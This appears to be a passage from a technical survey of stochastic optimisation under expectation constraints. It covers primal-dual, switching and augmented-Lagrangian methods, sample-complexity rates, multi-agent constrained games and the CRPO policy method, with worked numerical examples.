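Slater's condition is used twice. It guarantees that λ\* exists and gives an upper bound on it that depends on the room to spare, ρ. That bound is then used to limit λ_k, which is necessary because a large multiplier makes the slopes, and therefore S², large. The standard method caps λ_k at the bound on λ\* plus 1. In the example, Slater's condition gave λ\* ≤ 3, so the cap is 4. Then S² is at most 68.25 and the bound on both expectations is 37/√N, so about 136,500 steps with one reading each keep them to at most 0.1.

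The bound is on E[g(x̄)], not on the expected violation E[max(g(x̄), 0)]. Bounding the expected violation is harder because one would set λ to λ\* + 1 in runs that violate the constraint and to 0 in the others. That choice depends on the noise, so the sampling errors no longer average to zero.

A usable cap also requires a known Slater point and an estimate of f\*, and often neither is available. The four designs below do not use a cap.

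### Virtual queues

*Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (Yu, Neely and Wei, 2017) studies a harder problem, in which the decision-maker chooses x in each round before seeing that round's loss and constraint. The losses may change arbitrarily, even in response to earlier decisions, but the constraint samples must be independent draws from one distribution. Mannor and colleagues had shown that no method could guarantee that both average errors vanish if the constraints could change arbitrarily too. When the losses are also independent draws, the average decision solves the problem in this report's first section.

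The multiplier is replaced by a "virtual queue" Q, which grows when a reading exceeds the limit and drains when there is slack:

Q_{k+1} = max(Q_k + G(x_k, ξ_k) + G′(x_k, ξ_k)(x_{k+1} − x_k), 0).

The last term estimates how the step from x_k to x_{k+1} changes the constraint. The decision moves in the direction −(V F′ + Q_k G′) with step size 1/(2α), so Q_k/V acts as the multiplier. Over N rounds, V is √N and α is N.

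When the queue Q is very large, the step is almost entirely a step on the constraint, and Slater's condition guarantees a point that would shorten the queue by ρ per round on average. Yu and colleagues prove that once the queue exceeds a threshold of order √N, it shrinks by at least ρ/2 per round on average over the next √N rounds. Its expected length is therefore of order √N, and Q/V stays bounded without a cap. The sum of the constraint values is at most the final queue length plus a term of order √N, so their average is of order 1/√N. In the example, a run of 10,000 rounds has V = 100 and the queue settles near 100, so the average excess is about 0.01.

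The theorem assumes that X is bounded and that no sampled gradient or constraint value exceeds a fixed size, which rules out normally distributed noise. The bounds for individual runs are larger by only a factor of log N. Yu and colleagues note in a footnote that Slater's condition is unnecessary when the losses are also independent draws, provided a Lagrange multiplier exists.

Basu and Nandy say their rate matches that of an offline method limited to one constraint, a description that fits CSA. Their simulations don't show which method is better in practice, because the constraint never binds in them.

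### Tightening the limit to cancel the excess

The average excess of λ/(γN) is the price of starting the multiplier at zero, and its size is roughly predictable. Akhtar and colleagues therefore run a primal-dual method on the tightened constraint g(x) + υ ≤ 0, with υ proportional to 1/√N. The update for x is the basic one. The multiplier follows

λ_{k+1} = max((1 − γ²δ) λ_k + γ (G(x_k, ξ_k) + υ), 0).

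The factor 1 − γ²δ shrinks the multiplier slightly at every step, which replaces the cap on its size. Here δ = 4B², where B² bounds the mean squared norm of the sampled gradients.

However, the shrinkage also weakens the constraint. In the example, B² = 5, so δ = 20. With γ = 0.01 and no tightening, the method would settle where g(x) = 0.2λ, at x ≈ 1.14, with a violation of about 0.15. A tightening of 0.2 moves this point back to exactly x = 1 and λ = 1. So most of υ offsets the shrinkage, and only about 0.01 is needed for the start.

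Akhtar and colleagues prove that, with the right constants, the expected constraint values sum to at most zero over the run, while the optimality gap remains of order 1/√N. The bound on the gap depends on Slater's condition, which ensures that tightening the constraints by υ raises the best objective value by at most (2G_f D/ρ)υ, where G_f is the steepest slope of f. The sampled values and gradients need only bounded second moments, so Gaussian noise is allowed.

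"Zero violation" here means zero violation in expectation. If the tightening υ exactly cancels the predicted excess, the average constraint value is still above zero in about half of all runs. In the example, an extra tightening of 0.02 would reduce this to about one run in forty and worsen the objective by roughly 0.02. A small Slater margin ρ is a bigger problem. The tightening must not exceed ρ/2, but its prescribed constant can grow like 1/ρ³, so halving ρ could multiply the minimum run length by 2⁸ = 256.

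They also give a version that avoids the projection onto X, for sets where projecting takes a lot of computation. It keeps the zero bound, but its optimality gap shrinks only as N^(−1/4).

### Constraint extrapolation

Boob, Deng and Lan (2019), in *Stochastic First-order Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization*, attack the circling directly. Their method, ConEx, updates the multiplier with a forecast of the constraint instead of its current value. Let

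ℓ_k = G(x_{k−1}, ξ̄) + G′(x_{k−1}, ξ̄)(x_k − x_{k−1})

be the estimate of g(x_k) from the tangent at the previous point. ConEx then takes

λ_{k+1} = max(λ_k + s_k/τ, 0), with s_k = ℓ_k + (ℓ_k − ℓ_{k−1}),

and moves x with the new multiplier. If the constraint value has just risen, the method assumes that it will rise by as much again. The sample ξ̄ must be independent of the one used for the step on x, so each step needs two samples.

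In the circling problem, with exact readings and both step sizes equal to 0.1, the basic method moves 37% further from the solution on each turn. ConEx moves about 27% closer because its forecast reverses this drift, so even its last point converges. With noisy readings, the theorem again applies to the average of the points.

The assumptions are the weakest of the four. The noise must have bounded variance, X must be bounded, and some multiplier λ\* must exist, but running the method does not require knowing its size. The guarantee is also the strongest kind, since it bounds the expected violation and not just E[g(x̄)]. The expected violation and the optimality gap are both of order 1/√N.

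The user does choose a constant B ≥ 1, which works best when it is at least λ\* + 1. A poor guess makes the bound worse without breaking it. The part of the violation bound that comes from noisy readings is proportional to

29.4(λ\* + 1)²/B + 1.33B.

In the example, this expression is about 119 at B = 1, the smallest value allowed, and about 25 at its lowest, near B = 9. Choosing B = 1 instead of 9 therefore makes the accuracy nearly 5 times worse, or requires about 23 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. A value of B that is far too high is also harmful, since the expression is about 134 at B = 100 and keeps growing. A cap on λ would be riskier, because a cap below λ\* can prevent convergence to the solution.

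For smooth problems without noise, ConEx needs only about 1/ε steps, and Boob and colleagues argue that switching methods cannot easily exploit smoothness this way. But when the objective or the constraint is sampled, the number of steps for general convex problems rises to about 1/ε², and smoothness affects only a smaller term. Boob and colleagues also object that existing methods for sampled constraints, including CSA, need extra constraint evaluations or stochastic bounds and must assume that very large errors are rare.

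### Augmented Lagrangian steps

Zhang and colleagues start from a practical complaint, that stochastic first-order methods are often unstable and sensitive to the choice of parameters. Their method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual linear term. It first replaces F and G by their tangents at x_k for the current sample. Then it chooses x_{k+1} to minimise

F′ · (x − x_k) + [max(λ_k + r(G + G′ · (x − x_k)), 0)]²/(2r) + (α/2)|x − x_k|²

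over X, and sets λ_{k+1} to the quantity inside the square. For a run of N steps, α is √N and the penalty scale r is 1/√N.

In effect, the augmented step updates x using the multiplier that the step itself will produce. In the example, with exact readings, α = 4 and r = 0.25, suppose x = 1.5 and λ = 0.5. The basic update with step size 0.25 moves to x = 1.438 and λ = 0.656, while the augmented step moves to x = 1.394 and λ = 0.616. Because the augmented step accounts for the coming rise in λ, it moves x further and raises λ less. It requires solving a small optimisation problem each time. An earlier version used the sampled functions themselves instead of their tangents, which made this problem so hard to solve that the version's paper gave no numerical results.

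Zhang and colleagues assume Slater's condition and fixed bounds on every sampled function value and gradient, and bound the multiplier by the same drift argument as Yu and colleagues. The expected objective gap and constraint violation again shrink at the rate 1/√N, with extra logarithmic factors in the bounds for single runs. They report some advantage over existing first-order methods in applications such as Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimises one kind of error while capping the other.

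The scale r has to shrink as runs get longer. If r is fixed, the noise stays at full size when the maximum with zero is taken, and this biases the signal because the average of a maximum is not generally the maximum of the average. *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal-dual dynamics with sampled constraints* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for dynamics in which x follows the signal max(λ + rG, 0), where G is a noisy sample of the constraint value g, and λ moves towards that signal. For example, if λ + rg is 1 and the noise multiplied by r is 3 or −3 with equal probability, the signal is 4 or 0, so its average is 2 instead of 1.

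They prove that such dynamics can settle at a wrong point. Their example is to minimise ½x² − hx subject to x ≤ 0, which has the solution x = 0 with multiplier h. With r = 1 and noise of ±τ, where τ > h, the dynamics have a stable resting point at x = (h − τ)/2 and λ = (h + τ)/2. For h = 1 and τ = 3, this is x = −1 and λ = 2. The point looks safe because it satisfies the constraint with slack, but its objective value is 1.5, while the constrained minimum is 0. Taking smaller steps on x and λ does not correct the error. The same failure occurs in the running example, where the dynamics rest at x ≈ 0.77 instead of 1 with noise of ±1 and r = 2.

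The basic update avoids this bias in the limit because it multiplies each reading by a step size that goes to zero. The scale 1/√N has the same effect in Zhang and colleagues' method, but holding r fixed for stability does not remove the bias. Liu and colleagues propose smoothing the readings with a moving average, as in the momentum version of switching, and using the smoothed value in the signal. Provided that the weight on new readings shrinks more slowly than the step size, x and λ converge to a solution and its multiplier with probability 1, using a fixed number of samples per step and no averaging of the iterates. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it requires the constraint's slope to be bounded over the whole space. The running example fails that condition because the slope of ½(x² − 1) is x, which is unbounded.

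### The general convex rates

The table gives the number of constraint readings that each method needs for an optimality gap of order ε, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Constraint readings | Guarantee on the constraint | Main conditions besides convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, fresh batch for every test | 1/ε⁴ | violation of order ε with high probability | very large errors are rare |
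| Switching with STORM estimates | 1/ε³ | violation of order ε with high probability | noise in differences shrinks with distance |
| Virtual queue | 1/ε² | expected value of order ε | Slater's condition, bounded readings |
| Conservative tightening | 1/ε² | expected value at most 0 | Slater's condition, bounded average squares |
| Constraint extrapolation | 1/ε² | expected violation of order ε | a multiplier exists, bounded variance |
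| Stochastic augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε² | order ε in expectation | Slater's condition, bounded readings |

Akhtar and colleagues credit CSA and Basu and Nandy's extension with an error of order 1/√N after N calls for a sample. That is right if the constraint is known exactly or if only steps are counted, but it omits the samples used to test the constraint. When these samples are noisy and count toward the total, primal-dual methods need about 1/ε² samples, while switching methods that draw a fresh batch for each test need about 1/ε⁴, or 10,000 times as many at ε = 0.01. The primal-dual advantage is smaller if stored samples can be reused with little computation, because a switching method with one fixed sample also needs only about 1/ε² draws. If g has a known formula, both families take about 1/ε² steps, and switching needs neither a multiplier nor Slater's condition.

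### Without convexity

All of these guarantees assume convexity, which neural networks and most policy parameterizations lack. Without it, a method is usually guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where no small permitted move lowers the objective at a first-order rate. Boob and colleagues reach approximate stationary points by adding enough curvature to the objective and constraints to make them strongly convex near the current point, solving that problem with ConEx, and repeating from the new point. *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (Bollapragada and Kumar, 2026) reports that this takes about 1/ε⁶ samples, and lists other methods that need 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε⁴ under a condition on the constraint gradients.

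A stationary point may not be a local minimum. The function x² − y² is flat at the origin, but any move along y lowers it. Bollapragada and Kumar therefore also require that the Lagrangian has almost no downward curvature in any direction that keeps the constraints unchanged to first order. Their framework solves a sequence of augmented Lagrangian problems with methods that use sampled curvature, and updates the multiplier between them. The number of problems grows only like log(1/ε), but each one needs many samples. If the tolerances on slope and curvature are both ε, the total is about 1/ε¹⁰ samples, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best of the unconstrained methods they build on.

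Bollapragada and Kumar describe these as the first such sample counts for expectation constraints. The counts apply to constraints that require an average to equal zero. One can rewrite an inequality g(x) ≤ 0 in that form as g(x) + z = 0 with z ≥ 0, but their counts for specific solvers assume that the variables are otherwise unrestricted, and z ≥ 0 violates that assumption.

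## Faster rates under strong convexity

The 1/√N bounds cover functions that are nearly flat around the solution. If the functions have a minimum amount of curvature, a method that uses it can converge much faster.

Take the objective of the one-variable example without its constraint, and let x be any number. The sampled slope is x − 2 − ξ, so a step of size 1/k gives

x_{k+1} = x_k − (1/k)(x_k − 2 − ξ_k) = (1 − 1/k) x_k + (1/k)(2 + ξ_k).

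This is the rule for updating a running average. After N steps, x equals 2 plus the average of the N draws and no longer depends on the starting point. The error in x is still about 1/√N, but the objective rises with the square of the distance from 2, so the expected optimality gap is only 1/(2N), or 0.01 after 50 steps. With an objective like |x − 2|, the same error in x would leave a gap of order 1/√N.

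### What curvature adds to the proof

The proof for cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA) follows the squared distance d_k² from x_k to the solution. If f is strongly convex, an objective step makes more progress than convexity alone guarantees:

⟨f′(x_k), x_k − x\*⟩ ≥ f(x_k) − f\* + (μ/2) d_k².

The extra term turns the earlier inequality into

d²_{k+1} ≤ (1 − μγ_k) d²_k − 2γ_k (f(x_k) − f\*) + γ_k² |h_k|².

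If g is also strongly convex, constraint steps satisfy the same inequality with g(x_k) in place of f(x_k) − f\*. The bound for every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by 1 − μγ_k. This contraction dominates far from the solution, but the last term dominates close to it, so the step sizes have to decrease.

Let μ = 1 and γ_k = 2/(k + 1). Multiplying the inequality by k(k + 1) gives

k(k + 1) d²_{k+1} ≤ (k − 1)k d²_k − 4k (f(x_k) − f\*) + 4|h_k|².

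The first term on the right is the left side of the previous step's inequality, so summing over all N steps cancels the distances. That term is zero at k = 1, so the bound does not depend on the starting point. The gap at step k has weight k, and these weights add up to about N²/2, while the noise terms add up to a multiple of N. Dividing the total noise by the total weight gives the 1/N rate.

In the example, the average of |h_k|² is at most 5. With a constant tolerance η, adding up and dividing by 4 gives, on average over the noise,

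η Σ_{constraint steps} k + Σ_{objective steps} k (f(x_k) − f\*) ≤ 5N.

Lan and Zhou set η = 40/N here, and the two cases of the earlier proof return with the new weights. Any half of the steps has weights that add up to at least N(N + 2)/8. If at least half are constraint steps, the first term is at least 5(N + 2), so the second must be negative. Otherwise the weighted average gap is at most 40/(N + 2). The method returns the average of the objective-step points with weights k. (This proof also treats the set of objective steps as fixed, which is the flaw discussed earlier.)

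### The constants, and what they assume

For general curvatures μ_F and μ_G, Lan and Zhou use steps of 2/(μ_F(k + 1)) on the objective and 2/(μ_G(k + 1)) on the constraint. With R the larger of M_F²/μ_F² and M_G²/μ_G², and the ordinary distance, their Corollary 16 states

E[f(x̄)] − f\* ≤ 8μ_F R/(N + 2) and g(x̄) ≤ 8μ_G R/N.

In the example, both curvatures are 1, M_F² is 5 and M_G² is 4, so R = 5 and the bounds are about 40/N. A guarantee of 0.1 takes 400 steps, compared with about 57,400 under the general bound, and a guarantee of 0.01 takes 4,000 instead of 5.7 million. The constraint also starts to matter sooner, because the prescribed tolerance falls below 1.5, the largest value of g on X, after 27 steps instead of 256.

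Curvature also limits how far the decision x can be from the solution when the gap and g(x) are small. In the example, f(x) + g(x) = (x − 1)² + 1, so the squared distance to the solution equals the gap plus g(x). After 400 steps, this squared distance is at most 0.2 on average, which still allows a typical distance of 0.45. Getting x to within 0.1 of the solution takes 8,000 steps. When the functions are nearly flat, a point with a tiny gap can lie far from the solution.

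The theorem assumes that the objective and the constraint are both strongly convex and that the method can evaluate the constraint exactly. These assumptions rule out the CVaR limit from the portfolio problem and every linear constraint, such as a budget cap.

A small amount of curvature may not help either. If μ_G were 0.01 and the slope bounds stayed the same, R would be 40,000 and a gap of 0.1 would take about 3.2 million steps, so the general bound would be better. Adding (c/2)|x|² to a flat objective does not give a faster rate. The added term changes the answer by no more than ε only if c is about ε or smaller, and a bound proportional to 1/(cN) then requires at least about 1/ε² steps, as it would without the added curvature.

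The step sizes also depend on μ, and overestimating it can make convergence much slower. Suppose the objective is 0.025x², with curvature 0.05, and the user assumes a curvature of 1. Even with exact gradients, step k multiplies x by 1 − 0.1/(k + 1), so a run that starts at x = 1 is still at 0.26 after a million steps. With the correct μ, the run reaches the minimum in one step.

### Curvature in the objective alone

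Often the objective is strongly convex but the constraint is linear. The proof of the faster rate for CSA then fails, because a constraint step no longer contracts the distance to the optimum and the terms no longer cancel. Only the general bound of about 1/ε² steps still applies.

Primal-dual methods do better. For any λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian f + λg is at least as strongly convex as f, so every step on x contracts. The steps on λ lack this property because the Lagrangian is linear in λ.

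*Stochastic First-order Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* gives constraint extrapolation (ConEx) a separate choice of step sizes for strongly convex problems, and obtains convergence of the last iterate as well as of the average. One can see what to expect by counting error terms. Let the steps on x shrink like 1/k, let the steps on λ grow like k/c for some constant c, and give the point at step k a weight of k. After N steps there are three errors:

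- noise in the sampled slopes contributes about 1/N;
- the distance of the starting multiplier from λ\* contributes about c/N²;
- noise in the constraint readings contributes about N/c.

If the constraint is known exactly, the last error is zero, c can stay fixed, and the total error is of order 1/N. If the constraint readings are noisy, c has to grow with the length of the run. The last two errors balance when c is about N^1.5, and both are then of order 1/√N, so noise in the constraint cancels the benefit of strong convexity.

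### A sampled constraint

Lan and Zhou say only that similar techniques would handle a sampled constraint in the strongly convex case. Jordan and colleagues did the analysis because they needed it as part of a learning algorithm.

They start from functions that may curve downwards, but by no more than a known amount, and add a multiple of the squared distance from a fixed point x′ to make them strongly convex. Their assumptions are:

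- the sampled slopes and constraint values are correct on average, and the slopes have bounded mean squares;
- the objective lies between 0 and a known maximum;
- the run starts at a point that violates the constraint by at most ε;
- the average of J constraint readings misses the true value by more than t/√J with probability at most 4e^(−t/σ) + 2e^(−t²/σ²).

The last condition is weaker than Lan and Zhou's, which allowed only the second kind of term. Jordan and colleagues needed the weaker version because an episode that stops at random occasionally runs very long, which can make its cost very large.

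They also changed the algorithm to test the original constraint g, without the added squared distance, and to return a single point instead of an average. Since g itself need not be convex, an average of points that pass the test might fail it. The method draws the point at random from the objective steps in the second half of the run, with later steps more likely.

The theorem bounds the expected gap by ε² and the expected value of g by ε. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about 1/ε² steps with about 1/ε² readings per test, or 1/ε⁴ readings in all. The unequal targets suit the application. If one wants both errors below ε, 1/ε steps are enough, but each test still needs 1/ε² readings, for a total of 1/ε³. Without curvature, switching with fresh batches needed 1/ε⁴ readings. The proof has the same weakness as CSA's, because it bounds the estimation error without conditioning on the outcome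 of each test.

### The limits on any method

Could a cleverer method beat these rates? Two small problems show where the limits lie.

Suppose the objective is ½(x − θ)², where θ is either δ or −δ, and each sample is θ plus noise with standard deviation 1. Any x that a method returns has a gap of at least ½δ² for one of the two values. To do better, the method must find out which value is true, which takes about 1/δ² samples. Setting ½δ² = ε gives about 1/(2ε) samples. So 1/ε is the best possible order with a noisy objective, even without a constraint, and Lan and Zhou are right to call their rate optimal.

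When the constraint is noisy, strong convexity doesn't remove the need for about 1/ε² readings. In the running example, let the constraint be either ½(x² − 1) + 2ε ≤ 0 or ½(x² − 1) − 2ε ≤ 0, and let each reading carry noise of ±1. To keep the violation below ε in the tight case, a method must return a point with ½(x² − 1) ≤ −ε, where the objective is about 1 + ε. In the loose case the best value is about 1 − 2ε, so that point has a gap of about 3ε, and no single answer serves both cases. The method therefore has to distinguish an average of 2ε from one of −2ε, which takes about 1/ε² readings, or roughly 10,000 for ε = 0.01. This holds even though both functions here are strongly convex.

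The table gives the number of samples needed to reach a gap and a violation of order ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The switching method in the last row draws a fresh batch for every test.

| Sampled | Strongly convex | Switching | Primal-dual | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objective | both functions | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| objective | objective only | 1/ε² | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| both functions | both functions | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

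### Adding curvature to a policy problem

Policy problems are not convex, as the example of the robot with two doors showed. However, the value of a policy usually changes smoothly with its probabilities, so the value's curvature lies between −L and L for some number L. Adding (1/2η)|π − π′|² with η = 1/(2L) contributes a curvature of 2L, so the sum has curvature of at least L. As in the nonconvex version of ConEx, a method can add this term to both the objective and the constraint, and move the centre π′ to the solution of each subproblem.

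Moving the centre π′ avoids the difficulty with artificially added curvature. The squared distance between π and π′ and its gradient are both zero at π = π′. If π′ solves the new problem, the added terms have no effect there, so π′ is also a stationary point of the original problem.

Jordan and colleagues use this construction for several agents that learn at the same time. All agents see the same state, and the next state depends on all their actions. Each has its own reward, but they share one cost and one limit, V_c(π) ≤ b, where π now stands for all their policies together. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a single function Φ, the potential, such that when any one agent changes its policy, its own expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. A team with a common reward is the simplest case.

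The aim is a constrained Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that satisfies the limit and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, unless the change breaks the limit. Each agent learns independently, seeing the state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost, but not what the others do.

### Why duality fails with several agents

Suppose two robots can each carry or wait. They earn a reward of 1 only if both carry, and each robot that carries adds a cost of ½. The expected cost may not exceed ½. If they carry with probabilities p and q, independently of each other, the expected reward is pq and the cost limit becomes p + q ≤ 1. The highest expected reward is ¼, at p = q = ½.

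If they could toss one shared coin and either both carry or both wait, they would earn ½ at the same cost. The Lagrangian has the same maximum with or without a shared coin. Its maximum over p and q is 1 − λ/2 for λ up to 1 and λ/2 beyond that, so the lowest bound is ½, at λ = 1. The duality gap is therefore ¼. The coin-toss step in the proof of zero duality gap fails here because no pair of independent policies can reproduce a shared coin.

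A primal-dual method also has practical trouble in this example. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian has two best joint policies, one where both robots always carry and one where both always wait. The correct solution, p = q = ½, is only a saddle point of the Lagrangian in p and q. If p, q and λ take small gradient steps from a nearby point with p = q, they spiral away from the solution, whatever the multiplier's step size relative to that of the policies.

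Jordan and colleagues credit Alatur and colleagues with showing in 2023 that strong duality can fail in these games. The remedy proposed then was for the agents to take turns learning, which requires someone to organise the turns. While one agent learns, the others keep their policies fixed, so the learning agent faces an ordinary constrained Markov decision process.

### The proximal step

Instead of using a multiplier, Jordan and colleagues repeat the following update, written here for maximisation:

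π_{t+1} maximises Φ(π) − (1/2η)|π − π_t|²

subject to V_c(π) + (1/2η)|π − π_t|² + β ≤ b.

The small margin β allows for error in an inexact solver. When the solution is exact, the added squared term makes the limit stricter the further the agents move, so each new joint policy is itself within the limit.

For the two robots, L = 1 and the added term is the plain squared distance. From p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, with β = 0, the first update gives (p, q) ≈ (0.38, 0.52) and the second gives (p, q) ≈ (0.44, 0.55). The reward rises from 0.08 to 0.20 and then to 0.24, while the cost stays just below its limit of ½.

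A switching method solves each of these subproblems. The agents can run it without a coordinator, even though none of them knows Φ or the other agents' policies. The gradient of Φ with respect to one agent's policy equals the gradient of that agent's own expected reward, which the agent can estimate from its own episodes. The squared distance is also a sum of one term per agent. If all agents step simultaneously, their joint update is therefore exactly one step of the central method.

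The squared distance in the constraint depends on every agent's movement, so the agents test only the shared cost, which they all observe. This is why the theorem above had to use the original g. If the estimated cost is acceptable, each agent takes a step on its own reward. Otherwise, it takes a step on the cost.

All agents still have to coordinate by running the same algorithm, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, and by using the same randomly chosen step as the solver's output, which in practice would mean agreeing on a random seed.

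### What the guarantee requires and costs

The agents must start from a known joint policy that satisfies the limit strictly. Finding one can be as hard as solving an unconstrained game, although it may be easy if the agents hardly affect one another. Every subproblem must also have a solution that satisfies the limit by at least a fixed margin ζ, whatever strictly safe policy it starts from. For the two robots, ζ = 1/16 works. The worst case is near p = 1 and q = 0, where only the first robot can lower the cost. Finally, every reachable state must have a positive probability of being the starting state.

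With exact slopes and values, the algorithm needs about 1/ε² outer updates, each with about 1/ε² switching steps. For at least one of the resulting policies, no agent can gain more than ε on average by deviating, but the theorem doesn't identify that policy.

Sampling greatly increases the computation required. The slope estimates become very noisy when an action's probability is close to zero, because the formula divides by that probability. Each agent therefore keeps every action's probability above a floor proportional to ε. Even so, the variance of the estimates grows like 1/ε, which raises the number of switching steps to about 1/ε³. With 1/ε² episodes for each step, the total is about 1/ε⁷. For ε = 0.1 that is ten million episodes, before multiplying by large constants. One of these contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)^4.5, which is about 32,000 at γ = 0.9. Jordan and colleagues compare their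 total with 1/ε⁵ for both independent learning without a constraint and constrained agents that take turns.

The figure of 1/ε⁷ may be too low, because one step of the proof doesn't hold as printed. The proof uses the subproblem's Lagrangian to show that the solver's output lies within about ε of the subproblem's exact solution. The constraint term in that Lagrangian should be V_c(π) + (1/2η)|π − π_t|² + β − b, but the printed inequality has V_c(π) − b − β, which omits the squared distance and has the wrong sign on β. When V_c(π) ≤ b, the printed term is never positive, but the correct one can be positive and of order ε. The argument then bounds the output's distance from the exact solution only by about √ε.

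The argument works again if the solver meets its tightened limit to within ε². With exact values, this does not raise the order of the number of steps, because the tolerance already shrinks that far. With sampled values, each test would need about 1/ε⁴ episodes instead of 1/ε², which would raise the total to about 1/ε⁹.

### Pollution and electricity

Jordan and colleagues tried the sampled algorithm on two small games with two, four and eight agents, and repeated each setting ten times.

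In the first game, each factory chooses between clean production, with a profit of 2, and dirty production, with a profit of 4. If any factory chooses dirty, the next state is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4. The constraint limits clean production, to represent a minimum level of total output. Each clean choice adds 1 to the constraint cost, which is limited to 12 per episode. Episodes last ten steps, so an average of 1.2 factories may be clean at each step. This allows 60% of choices to be clean with two factories, but only 15% with eight.

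In the second game, small electricity producers each decide how many units to sell, from zero to four, while demand varies with their sales and the weather. The constraint limits their combined supply to 16 units per episode, or 1.6 per step.

The potential levelled off in both games. The factories approximately met the output requirement, and the producers stayed within the supply limit on average. Each run took 400,000 to one million episodes in the pollution game and 120,000 to 240,000 in the electricity game, which are large numbers for problems with two and five states.

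The runs support the theorem only indirectly. Jordan and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, used the solver's last point instead of a random earlier one, and tuned the step sizes. They say the runs converged to a constrained Nash equilibrium, but their plots show only the potential and the cost, not how much an agent could still gain by deviating. They also didn't compare their algorithm with another, such as a primal-dual method, so we can't tell from these games how much the failure of duality matters in practice.

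### Hidden convexity

An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. If both robots in the carrying example always wait, neither can gain by carrying alone, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium with a reward of zero. It also satisfies the limit strictly, which makes it a valid starting point. With exact slopes, the algorithm would stay there forever, since the slopes of pq are zero and the squared distance only discourages movement. (In the sampled version, the floor on probabilities would push the robots away from this point.)

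A single agent can do better because its problem has hidden convexity, meaning that an invertible change of variables makes it convex. For a policy, the new variables are the visit frequencies. The method doesn't need to compute them, since their existence is enough to show that it can't get stuck at a suboptimal point.

If the earlier robot with two doors, whose reward was also pq, starts at the second door in a tenth of all episodes, its expected reward is 0.9pq + 0.1q. If u is the probability that it passes the first door and w the probability that it passes the second, then its expected reward is w, and the policy can be recovered from p = u/0.9 and q = w/(u + 0.1). The denominator u + 0.1 is never below 0.1, so a small change in the frequencies u and w requires only a limited change in the policy.

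Moving a tenth of the way from (0, 0) to the best policy, (1, 1), in terms of frequencies, gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.53, and raises the reward to exactly a tenth of its maximum. From any policy whose reward is G below the global maximum, moving a fraction α of the way to the best policy gains at least αG. The policy itself moves by at most αC for some constant C, so the squared-distance term subtracts at most α²C²/(2η). For small α the gain is larger, so proximal steps stop improving the reward only at a global optimum. If ηG/C² is at most 1, setting α to this value shows that a proximal step improves the reward by at least ηG²/(2C²).

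The argument still holds under a cost limit if some policy satisfies the limit strictly. The target is then a near-optimal policy that satisfies it with a little slack. The expected cost is also linear in the frequencies, so the path gains slack in proportion to α, while the squared distance in the constraint uses up only an amount proportional to α². With exact constraint values, about 1/ε proximal steps bring the policy to within ε of the best permitted reward. Each subproblem must be solved to an accuracy of about ε², which takes about 1/ε² switching steps, so the total is about 1/ε³. This is fewer than the 1/ε⁴ steps for an equilibrium among several agents, and the result is stronger.

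The constant C grows when some states are rarely visited. C is infinite in the original version of the example, where the robot always starts at the first door. A robot that never passes the first door learns nothing about the second, and it too can get stuck at (0, 0).

A varied start would not help the two carrying robots. The midpoint between both waiting and both carrying is a shared coin toss, which independent robots can't produce, so the path leaves the set of available policies. Hidden convexity holds only for each agent separately, with the other agents' policies fixed. The equilibrium proof uses this property to show that, at a joint policy that is stationary to within ε, no agent can gain more than about (D/(1 − γ) + 1)ε by changing only its own policy. Here D bounds how much more often the agents can visit a state than the game starts there. With D = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound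 is about 101ε.

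## Switching between reward and cost: CRPO

Jordan and colleagues had to add curvature to their policy problem before they could use a switching method. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) apply the switching rule directly to a single agent's policy. Their method, constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), adapts the cooperative stochastic approximation that Lan developed with Zhou. They avoid using a multiplier because primal-dual methods can be sensitive to its starting value and step size.

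### One update

CRPO uses one set of action values for the reward and one for each cost. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of that reward or cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Each update has three parts.

1. Estimate the action values of the reward and of every cost under the current policy.
2. Estimate each expected cost by averaging its action values over the starting states and the policy's actions there. This needs no new episodes.
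3. If every estimated cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance η, record the policy and take one step to raise the reward. Otherwise pick any cost that is too high and take one step to lower it.

After T updates, CRPO returns one of the recorded policies, chosen at random.

The step can come from any standard policy-learning method. Xu and colleagues prove their theorems for the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2002. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but equal moves can have very different effects on behaviour. Suppose the probability of an action is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Moving w from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while moving w from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring a step's size by how much the action probabilities change.

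For a policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, the natural gradient step is simple. It multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the action value, and then rescales so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1:

new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(α Q_r(s, a)/(1 − γ)),

where α is the step size. A step on a cost uses −Q_c in place of Q_r.

The formula does not contain the number of visits to a state. This matters for the earlier robot, which had to pass two doors and could get stuck because it rarely reached the second one. With exact action values, the natural gradient improves the robot's behaviour at the second door without being slowed by how rarely it gets there. The difficulty is then to estimate the action values at a door the robot rarely sees.

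### Six updates of the fast/slow vehicle

The one-state vehicle goes fast with probability p, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.2 per step. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. Going fast gives exactly 1 more reward and 1 more cost than going slow, so a reward step multiplies the odds of going fast by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and a cost step divides them by 1.65. With a tolerance of 0.02 per step and a start at p = 0.5, the run goes as follows.

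| Update | p = cost per step | Test: at most 0.22 | Step taken | Next p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | fails | cost | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.378 | fails | cost | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.269 | fails | cost | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.182 | passes | reward | 0.269 |
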